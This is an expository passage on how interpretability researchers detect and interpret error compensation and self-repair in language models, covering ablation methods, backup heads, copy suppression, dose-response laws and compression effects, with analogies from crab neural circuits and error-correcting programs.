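Shin and colleagues measured m in several tasks. It was zero for finding routes through a chain of rooms, where a wrong turn in any room spoils the route. For short Python programs, 5.9% of the combined programs were wrong and another 1.6% were right despite a faulty part. Checking only for wrong results would have missed about a fifth of the programs with a faulty part.

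The proportion was much higher for questions that require several facts. With the largest of three models, 70.5% of the combined answers to four-step questions were correct, but more than half of those correct answers (36.8% of all answers) contained at least one wrong step. For two-step questions, about one in seven correct answers did. These proportions are probably too high, because Shin and colleagues accepted alternative wordings for the final answer but not for the steps. Some of the masking is likely to be real, since the model saw the original question and all the source passages again at the last step and could have found the answer there without using its earlier answers.

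Such errors do no harm if the developers train only on the final answers, but they matter to anyone who treats the steps as an explanation or stores them as facts.

A wrong step can also cancel a fault in the rule. One of Shin and colleagues' tasks is to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. The rule splits the string in two, finds the longest run in each half and keeps the longer one. For 01111 followed by 11200, correct steps give runs of four and two, so the rule answers four, although the full string has a run of six ones. If the first step had wrongly reported six, the final answer would have been right, and correcting that step would have made it wrong. As with the teddy bear, the drop would have come from a fault elsewhere, in this case in the rule, that the correction exposed.

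Substitution misses an error that the next step masks completely, since replacing the −3 with 3 leaves the answer at 9.

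## Removing parts of a language model and reading the response

For most components of a language model, nobody knows what the correct output would be, so researchers cannot substitute it for the actual output. Instead, they usually remove the component and see how the model's predictions change. If the predictions hardly change, the component may do very little, or it may do a great deal and other components compensate when it is removed.

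### Direct and total effects

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each position separately) add their outputs to the residual stream. A normalisation step then rescales the stream, and a final matrix turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

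Because the stream is a sum, we can work out how much each component adds to the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this amount the component's direct effect. The component's total effect also includes what later components do in response to its output. Investigators measure the total effect by ablating the component, running the rest of the model, and comparing the logit before and after. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with an average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated text.

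If no later component used an attention head's output, ablating the head would lower the logit by its direct effect and no more. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the departure from this:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, which falls to about zero when they ablate the head. The logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

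Someone who looked only at the ablation would put the head's importance at 0.2, or at zero if the repair were complete. The head contributes 0.5 in the intact model, but the model loses only 0.2 when it is removed. Which number matters depends on what the investigator plans to do. Even the 0.2 can mislead engineers who compress a model by deleting heads, because the model may perform well with either of two heads removed but not with both removed.

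### From backup heads to noisy repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the missing last word is "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other one 99.3% of the time. Three heads, the "name movers", were mainly responsible for copying the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these "backup name movers". They also found two "negative name movers", which lowered the correct name's logit.

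McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so this kind of compensation can arise without training a network to work with some of its units missing. When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token the model currently rates most likely.

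This second finding suggests how repair can occur without any backup. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads it and adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. When the first component is ablated, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x. The formula counts the 0.7x difference as self-repair, even though no backup took over. In the names task, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative name movers, which subtract less when the name movers are ablated.

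Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a special task. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. The amount varied enormously from one token to the next, and removing a head that had supported the right token sometimes raised that token's logit. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair, very roughly 30%, to the normalisation step. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of this. Removing the head makes the numbers in the stream slightly smaller overall, so normalisation enlarges everything by 2%, and the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79. The logit has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.29, although no later head or neuron has responded to the ablation. Investigators can exclude this effect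 by holding the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which deletion obscures. Deleting a component allows only two states to be compared, the model with it and the model without it. Two states are not enough to distinguish a part that switches on when something is missing from one that always responds in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of the disturbance.

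They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and asked whether each statement was true. They scored the answer by its margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5, and Ahmad and colleagues define a dose λ so that, for the true statement, the activation is

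a(λ) = 5 + 3λ.

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value, 8. At 0 it has the midpoint value, 5, which no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has its partner's value, 2. At dose λ, the activation is a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original.

Every ordinary ablation then corresponds to some dose. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −1.67, which goes further than swapping in the opposite statement's value. For another pair, with activations of 6 and 5, the same ablation is a dose of −11. An investigator who applies it to both pairs therefore disturbs the second far more, which could explain some of the apparent noise in self-repair.

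To measure how a later unit r responds, they use one intervention inside another:

- Set the core to the chosen dose and record the margin.
- Run the partner statement with its own core moved equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and note r's activation there.
- Return to the original statement, keep its core at the chosen dose, replace r's activation with the one from the partner, and record the margin again.

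The fall in the margin is r's contribution, E(λ). It is positive if r supports the right answer and negative if r opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the same disturbance, so the damage to the core doesn't count as part of r's contribution.

Their proposed law is that the contribution changes along a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The first term, own, is what r contributes when the core carries no information about which statement is true. The slope γ is the strength of the coupling between r and the core. If γ is positive, r passes on the core's signal and is called a relay. If γ is negative, r's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and r is called a counterweight.

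One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an estimated own of −0.195 and an estimated γ of −0.653. Its contribution is therefore −0.848 at a dose of 1, −0.195 at 0 and +0.458 at −1. According to the dose law, the neuron opposes the answer at doses of 1 and 0, but less strongly at 0, where the core's signal is weaker. Someone who compared only those two doses would see a rise of 0.653 and might conclude that the neuron had started to support the answer.

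Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses (out-of-sample R²), depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues also tried the names task in GPT-2 Small, applying doses to two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups.

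The test at the half doses is weaker than it seems, because a part that switches on can also score well. Suppose a part's contribution is zero from dose 1 to dose 0, then rises steadily to 1 at dose −1. A line fitted at the original three doses predicts 0.08 and 0.58 at the half doses, where the actual values are 0 and 0.5, so its out-of-sample R² would be 0.89. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves, and a quadratic curve through the three original points predicted the half doses better.

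In another, more informative check, they left out dose 0 and fitted the line to the other four doses. The line missed the value at dose 0 by a median of 9% of each unit's range. For the imaginary switch, it would miss by 37.5%, so the typical unit begins to respond before the core's signal has disappeared. But the line would miss by only 8% for a part that switched on at dose ½, so this check can't distinguish such a part from one that responds gradually. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so the average could be close to a straight line even if a neuron switched on abruptly in every pair, but at a different dose in each.

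Caution is also warranted because the paper is a preprint from October 2026, and most of its evidence comes from one true-or-false task in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about a model's units in general, and another choice of units might give different results. The law covers only doses between −1 and 1, the range that natural inputs produce. Beyond that range, most responses level off.

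### Looking for dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) takes the idea of a backup more literally. It reports that removing GPT-2 Small's three name movers reduces the difference between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight documented backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each of the eleven heads separately.

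They prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if an investigator examines each part only in the intact model. Neither changes the output when removed. Their method therefore removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads. The score is

comp(u) = size of u's effect with the main heads removed − size of u's effect with them present.

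The size is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token. In a simplified example, suppose removing a head changes one logit by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the name movers have been removed. The head's score is 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63. A head that changes the logit by 0.8 in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

On the names task, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output, and the figure dropped to about 40%. The response therefore depends on which heads are missing as well as how badly the model is disturbed. With normalisation held fixed, the figure rose to 98.3%,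 so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers and holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The difference between the names' logits fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held fixed instead. This is better evidence than the ranking alone, because it shows that the model's performance after the removal depends on the change in these heads' outputs.

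The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method helped complete an account of how the model repeats a sequence more than random heads did, but they did better than the next most obvious heads in only five of the eight.

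### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe removal as activating a dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues reply, in effect, that the coupling existed before the removal, so nothing dormant needs activating. The disagreement is partly about words. A part can contribute almost nothing in the intact model and still follow the dose law if its two terms nearly cancel at a dose of 1. One example from Ahmad and colleagues' table is a neuron in Mistral-7B with an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its contribution is 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.188 at dose −1. Someone would call it a dormant backup after comparing the first two values but a counterweight after fitting the line.

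This example also shows that "counterweight" can be a misleading name, because the neuron's contribution never counts against the right answer. The negative slope means only that this contribution grows as the core's signal shrinks. Similarly, the documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small together push towards the right name even in the intact model. According to Gong and colleagues, they add 0.57 to the difference between the names' logits before the removal and 1.68 after it.

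The accounts do conflict about what happens between those two states. If the coupling is fixed, weakening the name movers slightly should immediately produce a small response from the backups. If the backups are a reserve, they should stay at their usual level until the weakening passes some threshold. Gong and colleagues found that the response grew as they removed more name movers, which fits a fixed coupling but would also fit several reserves with different thresholds.

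An investigator could separate these possibilities on the names task by weakening all three name movers together in many small steps, especially between doses of 1 and ½, while holding normalisation fixed. She would measure each backup head's response on single sentences instead of averages. A response that rises from the first step would support the dose law, and one that stays flat before rising would support a reserve.

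She should also vary what the name movers' outputs have in common for both names. The dose changes which name they favour but not this common part, which may include a signal that they have copied some name. A backup head that responds to that signal would not change with the dose but would still respond to a deletion. Two results give some reason to expect such heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the predicted name's logit, most backup heads hardly responded. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, two of the backup heads had no measurable slope. Reducing the common part and the difference between the names separately would show which one controls each head.

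The result would be evidence about whether a later part is repairing anything, because a response to something missing suggests repair more strongly than a fixed subtraction like the temperature reader's. Even then, the investigator caused the damage by removing a component, so the repair doesn't show that that component was doing anything wrong in the intact model.

### A head that lowers the right answer

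The negative name movers lower the right answer's logit in the intact model, so they might seem a clearer case of error. McDougall and colleagues studied the stronger of the two, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), on ordinary web text and found that it mainly does what they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On this account, the head lowers the logit of "Mary" in the names task because the name has already appeared and earlier heads predict it again.

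To test how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities. It preserved only 45% when they instead counted the size of every change in loss, helpful or harmful, so copy suppression is the head's main role but probably not its only one.

Removing the head raises the model's average loss on ordinary text, so the head improves predictions overall. The improvement is small, though the paper is inconsistent about its size. The losses in the paper's main chart are all a little above 3.03 and differ by at most about 0.014, but the effect given in a footnote is more than 0.05. The head also makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Half of its benefit comes from the 5% of tokens on which it matters most, and in a sample of these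 tokens, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

A part of a model can make the right answer less likely in most places and still reduce the average loss. Suppose that in ten places earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and that the repeated word is right in six places and the alternative in four. The loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right word, is 0.105 in the six places and 2.303 in the four, an average of 0.984. If a later head lowers the repeated word's probability to 0.6 and so raises the alternative's to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.511 in the six places and falls to 0.916 in the four. The average falls by almost a third, to 0.673.

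If an investigator kept only the six places where the model's first choice was right, the head would seem to do only harm. The names task comes close to this because the model is nearly always right on it. Ahmad and colleagues also used only statement pairs that the intact model judged correctly, so some of their counterweights may be useful on statements that the model gets wrong. The loss on a wider range of inputs would be a better guide to whether they are useful.

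Whether L10H7 is in error depends on what a head is required to do. If each head had to raise the right token's logit on every input, L10H7 would fail, but so would many other heads. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. If a head only has to reduce the average loss, L10H7 succeeds. The way the model was trained supports the second requirement, because all the heads were trained together on the loss of the whole model.

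In the calculation, the earlier layers give a probability of 0.9 to a word that is right 60% of the time, and the later head corrects this. If nobody uses their prediction before the correction, the layers and the head share the task of producing a good final probability. But if an engineer saves time by stopping the model early and using the prediction at that point, the earlier layers need to give reliable probabilities themselves. They don't, so the same head is then compensating for an error.

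The reason the head came to suppress copying is also uncertain. McDougall and colleagues suggest that training may have produced it to reduce overconfidence, restrain naive copying, or undo a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. They warn that the reason a head formed may differ from what it mainly does in the finished model. Anyone who defines a component's job by its training history would have to examine copies of the model saved during training, because the head's present usefulness can't establish why it formed.

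### Two paths to 36 + 59

Some parts produce outputs that look wrong separately, even though the parts don't oppose one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and indicates a sum of about 92. The other combines a final 6 with a final 9 and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Later parts combine these results, and the model answers 95.

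The combination works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the first path only has to get within 5 of the sum. Its estimate of 92 is close enough to pick out 95, while an estimate of 89 would fail because 85 would be nearer. (This is a simplification, since the model doesn't store a single estimate of 92.) The second path only has to give the last digit, and it does. As predictions of the whole sum, the two outputs would be wrong by 3 and 90, but neither path has to predict the whole sum. Both paths meet their specifications and neither cancels anything in the other's output, so this is a division of labour.

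To find the paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLP layers and traced which of its features influenced which others. They also recorded where each feature was active on a grid of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The features for last digits were active in a pattern that repeated every ten numbers, and those for approximate sums were active in broad diagonal bands. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in other text that required the same addition, such as a list of journal volumes where the model had to work out a year. This suggests that the path does the arithmetic rather than just recalling one memorized sum.

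However, the stand-in only approximates the model, and the tracing takes the model's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's own explanation doesn't help either. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

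Removing parts of the model can test this account. If only the last-digit path is suppressed, the model's answers should stay close to 95 but often end in the wrong digit. If only the path for approximate size is suppressed, they should usually end in 5 but may be wrong by tens. An investigator would also have to check for self-repair, because an answer that stayed at 95 could mean either that the suppressed path does nothing or that another part supplied the missing digit.

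## Testing whether an arrangement holds when conditions change

Suppose an investigator suppresses the path for last digits and the model answers 93 instead of 95. This shows that the answer depended on that path, but not that the two paths had been compensating for each other. Removing a component also ruins the answer in any division of labour that has no spare parts, even when no component is wrong. A network that adds 40 and 7 outputs 7 without the component for the tens and 40 without the component for the units. The network that estimates the weight of jam outputs 60 grams instead of 47 without its deduction for the glass.

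A part that the network does not depend on may still be faulty. The temperature network with a second sensor works just as well without its random estimator, but that estimator is still broken if its job is to report the temperature. Jointly trained ensembles do much worse when members drop out, but we can call this error compensation only because each member is supposed to predict the target.

It is more useful to ask whether two offsets have a common cause that will keep them equal when conditions change.

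### Offsets with a common cause

Suppose a system averages two predictors. On every training photograph, the high predictor is 3 above the target and the low predictor is 3 below it, so the error of the average is

(3 − 3)/2 = 0.

On some new photographs, the high predictor is 5 above the target while the low predictor is still 3 below. The error is now (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

But both biases might come from the same feature of the photograph, such as its brightness. Suppose the brightness, z, is 1 in all the training photographs, and the biases are 3z and −3z. If z rises to 5/3, the biases become +5 and −5, and the error stays at 0.

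The two systems behave identically on the training photographs, and an investigator could not tell them apart by testing them on more photographs like these. The investigator needs to find out why the biases match. They may continue to match if the same feature causes both. But if they depend on two features that happened to occur together in training, they will stop matching when one appears without the other, as when a correction depends on a speck that new images lack.

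Two biases with a common cause keep cancelling only if they respond to it equally. If the low predictor's bias is −3z², it cancels the other bias at z = 1, but at z = 2 the biases are +6 and −12, and the error of their average is −3. That is twice the size of the 1.5 error that would occur if the low predictor's bias had stayed at −3.

To test whether the two offsets have a common cause, the investigator can vary the suspected feature over a range, hold the others fixed as far as possible, and record both offsets and the final answer. The results help predict whether the answer will hold when conditions change, but they don't show whether the parts are in error. If each predictor is supposed to match the target, biases of 3z and −3z are both errors, even if they cancel reliably.

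A division of labour can also break down. Suppose the jam factory switches to jars that weigh 20 grams, and the network still deducts 13. A jar with 47 grams of jam now weighs 67 grams, and the network reports 54. The component that weighs the jar is still correct, but the deduction is now wrong. So a failure under new conditions doesn't prove that one part had been compensating for another's error under the old ones. To find out which part has failed, the investigator has to compare each part with its specification under the new conditions.

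### Crabs with different circuits and the same rhythm

Biologists have studied a similar problem in the crab *Cancer borealis*. Its pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons, controls muscles involved in digestion (*Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*). These neurons contain several kinds of ion channel, and a neuron's conductance for each kind measures how easily current can flow through those channels. Some currents raise the neuron's voltage and others lower it, so the circuit's rhythm depends on their balance. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023), any given conductance varies two- to sixfold between animals, but at 11°C their rhythms all look normal.

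Temperature is a common cause, because it affects every channel. But Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, point out that we shouldn't expect every process in a cell to respond to it equally. A process's Q₁₀ is the factor by which it changes when the temperature rises by 10°C. Suppose two opposing currents both have a strength of 10 units at 10°C, one with a Q₁₀ of 1.5 and the other with a Q₁₀ of 3. At 20°C their strengths are 15 and 30, so they no longer cancel. Marder notes that proteins that work together can have different Q₁₀s.

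Even so, the pyloric rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern between 7°C and 23°C in virtually all these crabs. Marder reports that random searches rarely find model circuits that can do this, and concludes that evolution has produced combinations of conductances that work together. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal, as one would expect if their conductances differ. How well the rhythm withstands heat also depends on the animals' histories. Crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost it by 31°C, while those caught in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had it. Testing the crabs only at 11°C would not have revealed the range over which the rhythm holds or these differences in how it fails.

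Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied such differences in simulation, where they knew every conductance. They modelled a circuit simpler than the pyloric circuit, in which two neurons inhibit each other and so fire in turn. They gave 750 model neurons random conductances for seven kinds of channel, with properties taken from the crab's nervous system, and joined the neurons in pairs. A circuit counted as functional if its neurons fired without overlapping, about half a cycle apart, with a period of 100 to 800 milliseconds. About half of the 281,625 possible pairs could form a functional circuit, and Onasch and Gjorgjieva examined 7,690 circuits in detail.

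Onasch and Gjorgjieva changed one conductance in one neuron at a time, in 15 steps down to zero and 15 steps up to twice its original value. At each step they scored how well the circuit kept its timing, from 1 for no change to 0 for a circuit that had stopped working, and they averaged these scores into a stability value. Circuits that had behaved almost identically before these changes differed widely in their responses. Raising one calcium conductance hardly affected most of them, while lowering another gave stability values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the changes silenced the neuron that had not been altered, so the part of a circuit that fails may not be the part that changed.

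Changing two conductances sometimes did less harm than changing one. The H conductance helps a neuron to fire again after inhibition, and lowering it disrupted most circuits. Also lowering the A conductance, which holds the voltage down, made nearly all circuits more stable, while raising it made nearly all less stable. Weakening both of these opposing currents preserves more of their balance than weakening only H, though it can't fully make up for the loss of H.

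Onasch and Gjorgjieva call whole circuits functional or stable and don't treat any single conductance as wrong. Their results suggest that the circuit is the right level to judge. A high value of one calcium conductance made a circuit more sensitive to a fall in A but less sensitive to a fall in H. The average value isn't a suitable standard either. Marder describes 164 model neurons that each fired one spike per burst, but a neuron built from their average conductances fired three. Since no single conductance has a correct value, opposing currents divide the labour rather than compensate for errors, even in a circuit that soon crashes.

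The offsets are most likely to stay matched when every conductance changes by the same factor. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of change preserved the firing pattern of model neurons but made them respond less to outside input. They explain that neurons can also produce the same pattern with different ratios between their conductances, but these neurons respond differently to temperature, acidity or a blocked channel.

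Damage and changed conditions together can reveal more than either alone. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked the H current in real pyloric circuits and warmed them from 11°C to 21°C. The block lowered the Q₁₀ of the rhythm's frequency from about 1.75 to about 1.35. Without the block, the neurons kept their relative timing as the temperature rose. With it, one kind of neuron already fired earlier in the cycle at 11°C, and fired earlier still as the circuits warmed.

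A living circuit can also adjust its conductances in the days after a disturbance, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. Onasch and Gjorgjieva left this slow adjustment out of their simulations, so their simulated circuits are a closer comparison for trained networks than the circuits of live crabs are.

### Compression and repair in language models

Engineers often compress language models by storing the weights less precisely or deleting parts of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models tolerated this less well than smaller ones on the names task. They used six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order.

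They first switched off some of the heads that copy the right name, which they call retrieval heads, and measured the margin between the two names' logits. The change in the margin obeys the identity

H = D − R − B − N.

D is how much support for the right name the damage removes, and H is how much the margin falls. The other three terms are the parts of the self-repair. R is released suppression, or how much less the copy-suppressing heads subtract. B is backup activity, the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute. N is the effect of normalisation.

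Gupta and colleagues tried to remove about the same amount of support from each model, with these results in logits:

| Parameters | Support removed (D) | Released suppression (R) | Backup activity (B) | Normalisation (N) | Fall in margin (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
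| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models slightly more than made up for the damage, while in the largest model about two thirds of the damage reached the output. Among the three, the smallest relied mainly on released suppression, and the other two relied almost entirely on backup activity.

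Gupta and colleagues conclude that released suppression and backup by other attention heads both offset less in larger models. They report that backup made up for 80% of the loss remaining after released suppression in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. This comparison exaggerates the change in backup, because much less loss remained in the smallest model (0.214 against 0.775). As a share of the support removed, backup was 20% in the smallest model and 17% in the largest, while released suppression fell from 73% to 9%. The evidence for a decline in backup therefore comes mostly from the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters.

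The smallest model also had more suppression to release. When it was intact, suppression lowered its margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. An engineer who mistook this suppression for an error and removed it would also remove the model's main protection against this kind of damage.

To find out what causes the responses, Gupta and colleagues cut only the links from the retrieval heads to the responding heads. The suppressing heads still subtracted less, so the retrieval heads' output controls them directly. This is why the two offsets shrink together. The backup heads hardly responded, which suggests that they react to wider changes in the computation. They still matter in the largest model, where the margin fell by 0.878 instead of 0.581 when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their original outputs.

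Compression had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit numbers and measured how much of the lost support reached the output. The fraction rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, with some variation in between. In the OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. They also deleted half of the eligible heads. Larger models repaired less of the damage when the deleted half included many of the most important retrieval heads, but there was no steady trend for more typical random choices.

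This evidence comes from one task, and the experiments left the suppressing heads intact, whereas compressing a whole model would affect them too. "Brittle" is also a strong word for the result, because the largest model's margin was about 4.3 logits before the damage, and a fall of 0.581 leaves the right name well ahead on average. Still, an engineer can't assume that a larger model will tolerate compression because a smaller one did.

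Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops because the earlier layers of small models favour the right name too strongly. The suppression and this excess tended to develop together during training, but nobody intervened to test whether one caused the other. The excess also disappeared from the average results when the researchers compared the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name. It is therefore too early to call the suppression a correction of the earlier layers' error.

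### Programs that correct errors as they run

Some corrections deal with errors that occur only occasionally while a system runs. *Simple versus Short* argues informally that Bayesian learning can favour programs that make such corrections, and Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove a version of the claim. Bayesian learning gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability in light of the data. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how that probability becomes concentrated as the data accumulate. Around a solution w, it depends mainly on

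nLₙ(w) + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, Lₙ(w) is the average loss on them, and λ is the solution's learning coefficient. A lower total means a higher probability. So if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ eventually gets more of the probability. The coefficient tends to be small when many nearby settings are almost as good as the solution itself.

In Murfet and Troiani's proof, the solutions are programs. A simulator reads a program's entries from a tape and may misread an entry each time it uses it. The parameters are the probabilities of these misreadings, which are all zero for the exact program. Suppose a program fails whenever the simulator misreads a certain entry, which happens with probability w. If w is 0.1, the program fails one time in ten. *Simple versus Short* suggests running the program several times and taking a majority vote.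 With three runs, the vote fails only if at least two runs fail, and the probability of this is

3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 0.028.

For small w, the probability of failure grows like w without the vote and like w² with it. The loss grows like the square of this probability, so it grows like w² without the vote and like w⁴ with it. The program with the vote therefore has a larger region of nearly perfect settings around it, and its λ for this parameter is ¼ instead of ½.

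More generally, let d be the number of kinds of misreading that the simulator may make. If a program gives the right answer despite any C or fewer of these misreadings, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With d = 4, the bound is 2 for a program that tolerates no misreadings and 1 for a program that tolerates one. If the two coefficients equal these bounds, the formula favours the second program by a factor of n, which is 10,000 after 10,000 examples.

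The result has several assumptions:

- Learning is Bayesian, some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, and there are many examples. With fewer examples, a wrong program with a small λ may have a higher probability than a right one.
- Only a chosen set of misreadings can occur. If the simulator could also misread the entry that determines the final output, no later step could correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about the case where every misreading is possible.
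- The bound is only an upper limit, so a program without error correction may have an even smaller λ for other reasons.

The bound also treats errors that need no correction as if they had been corrected. One of Murfet and Troiani's programs checks whether a string contains the letter A. Out of 30 possible misreadings, 24 never change its answer on six test strings when they occur alone, and for these 24 the bound falls from 12 to 6. Some of the 24 are harmless because the program doesn't use the misread entry on those strings.

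The majority vote works because the simulator reads the tape again for each run. If the tape contained a wrong entry, all three runs would make the same mistake and the vote would not correct it. A majority vote therefore needs errors with separate causes, unlike cancelling offsets, which need a common cause.

*Simple versus Short* leaves open whether training a neural network favours error correction, and proposes backup heads as a possible example. These heads are weak evidence that it does, since some may be counterweights that respond at every strength of the signal. But the paper's argument shows that correction can be part of a sound design. Each misreading is clearly an error because it differs from the entry on the tape, and the vote removes its effect. An engineer might add such a vote on purpose, so finding one in a trained network would be no reason to repair the program.

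### Changes to try

An investigator can test an arrangement by changing its inputs, damaging it, lowering its precision or fine-tuning one part. In each case she should record every part's output as well as the final answer.

- Change the inputs one feature at a time, and separate features that always occurred together in training. If both offsets change by the same amount, this supports a common cause, and the arrangement should hold over the range she tested. If only one changes and the answer gets worse, their match depended on the training conditions. If only one changes and the answer stays right, another part may be supplying the correct value.
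- Damage one part by degrees, then damage two parts together. If another part's opposing output shrinks in step with the damage, it probably responds to the damaged part, directly or through other parts. If the answer survives damage to either part but not to both, each can stand in for the other. If the answer fails as soon as one part is gone, this shows only that the system needs that part.
- Lower the precision of one part, then of the whole system. Suppose a weighbridge finds a load of 47 kilograms by subtracting an empty lorry's 60,000 from a total of 60,047. In the common 16-bit format, numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the total becomes 60,032 and the load becomes 32. A failure of this kind supports the view that the answer depends on a small difference between large numbers. It doesn't support a charge of error, since both weights were right before rounding.
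- Fine-tune one part while the others stay fixed. If two averaged predictors output 13 and 7 when the target is 10, training the high predictor on its own error moves it to 10, and the average falls to 8.5. This supports the view that the low predictor's shortfall was making up for the high one's surplus. If new inputs instead raise the high predictor to 15, training it on the error of the average brings it back only to 13. The system's answer is right again, but neither predictor is, so a recovery of this kind supports a restored match and not a repaired part.
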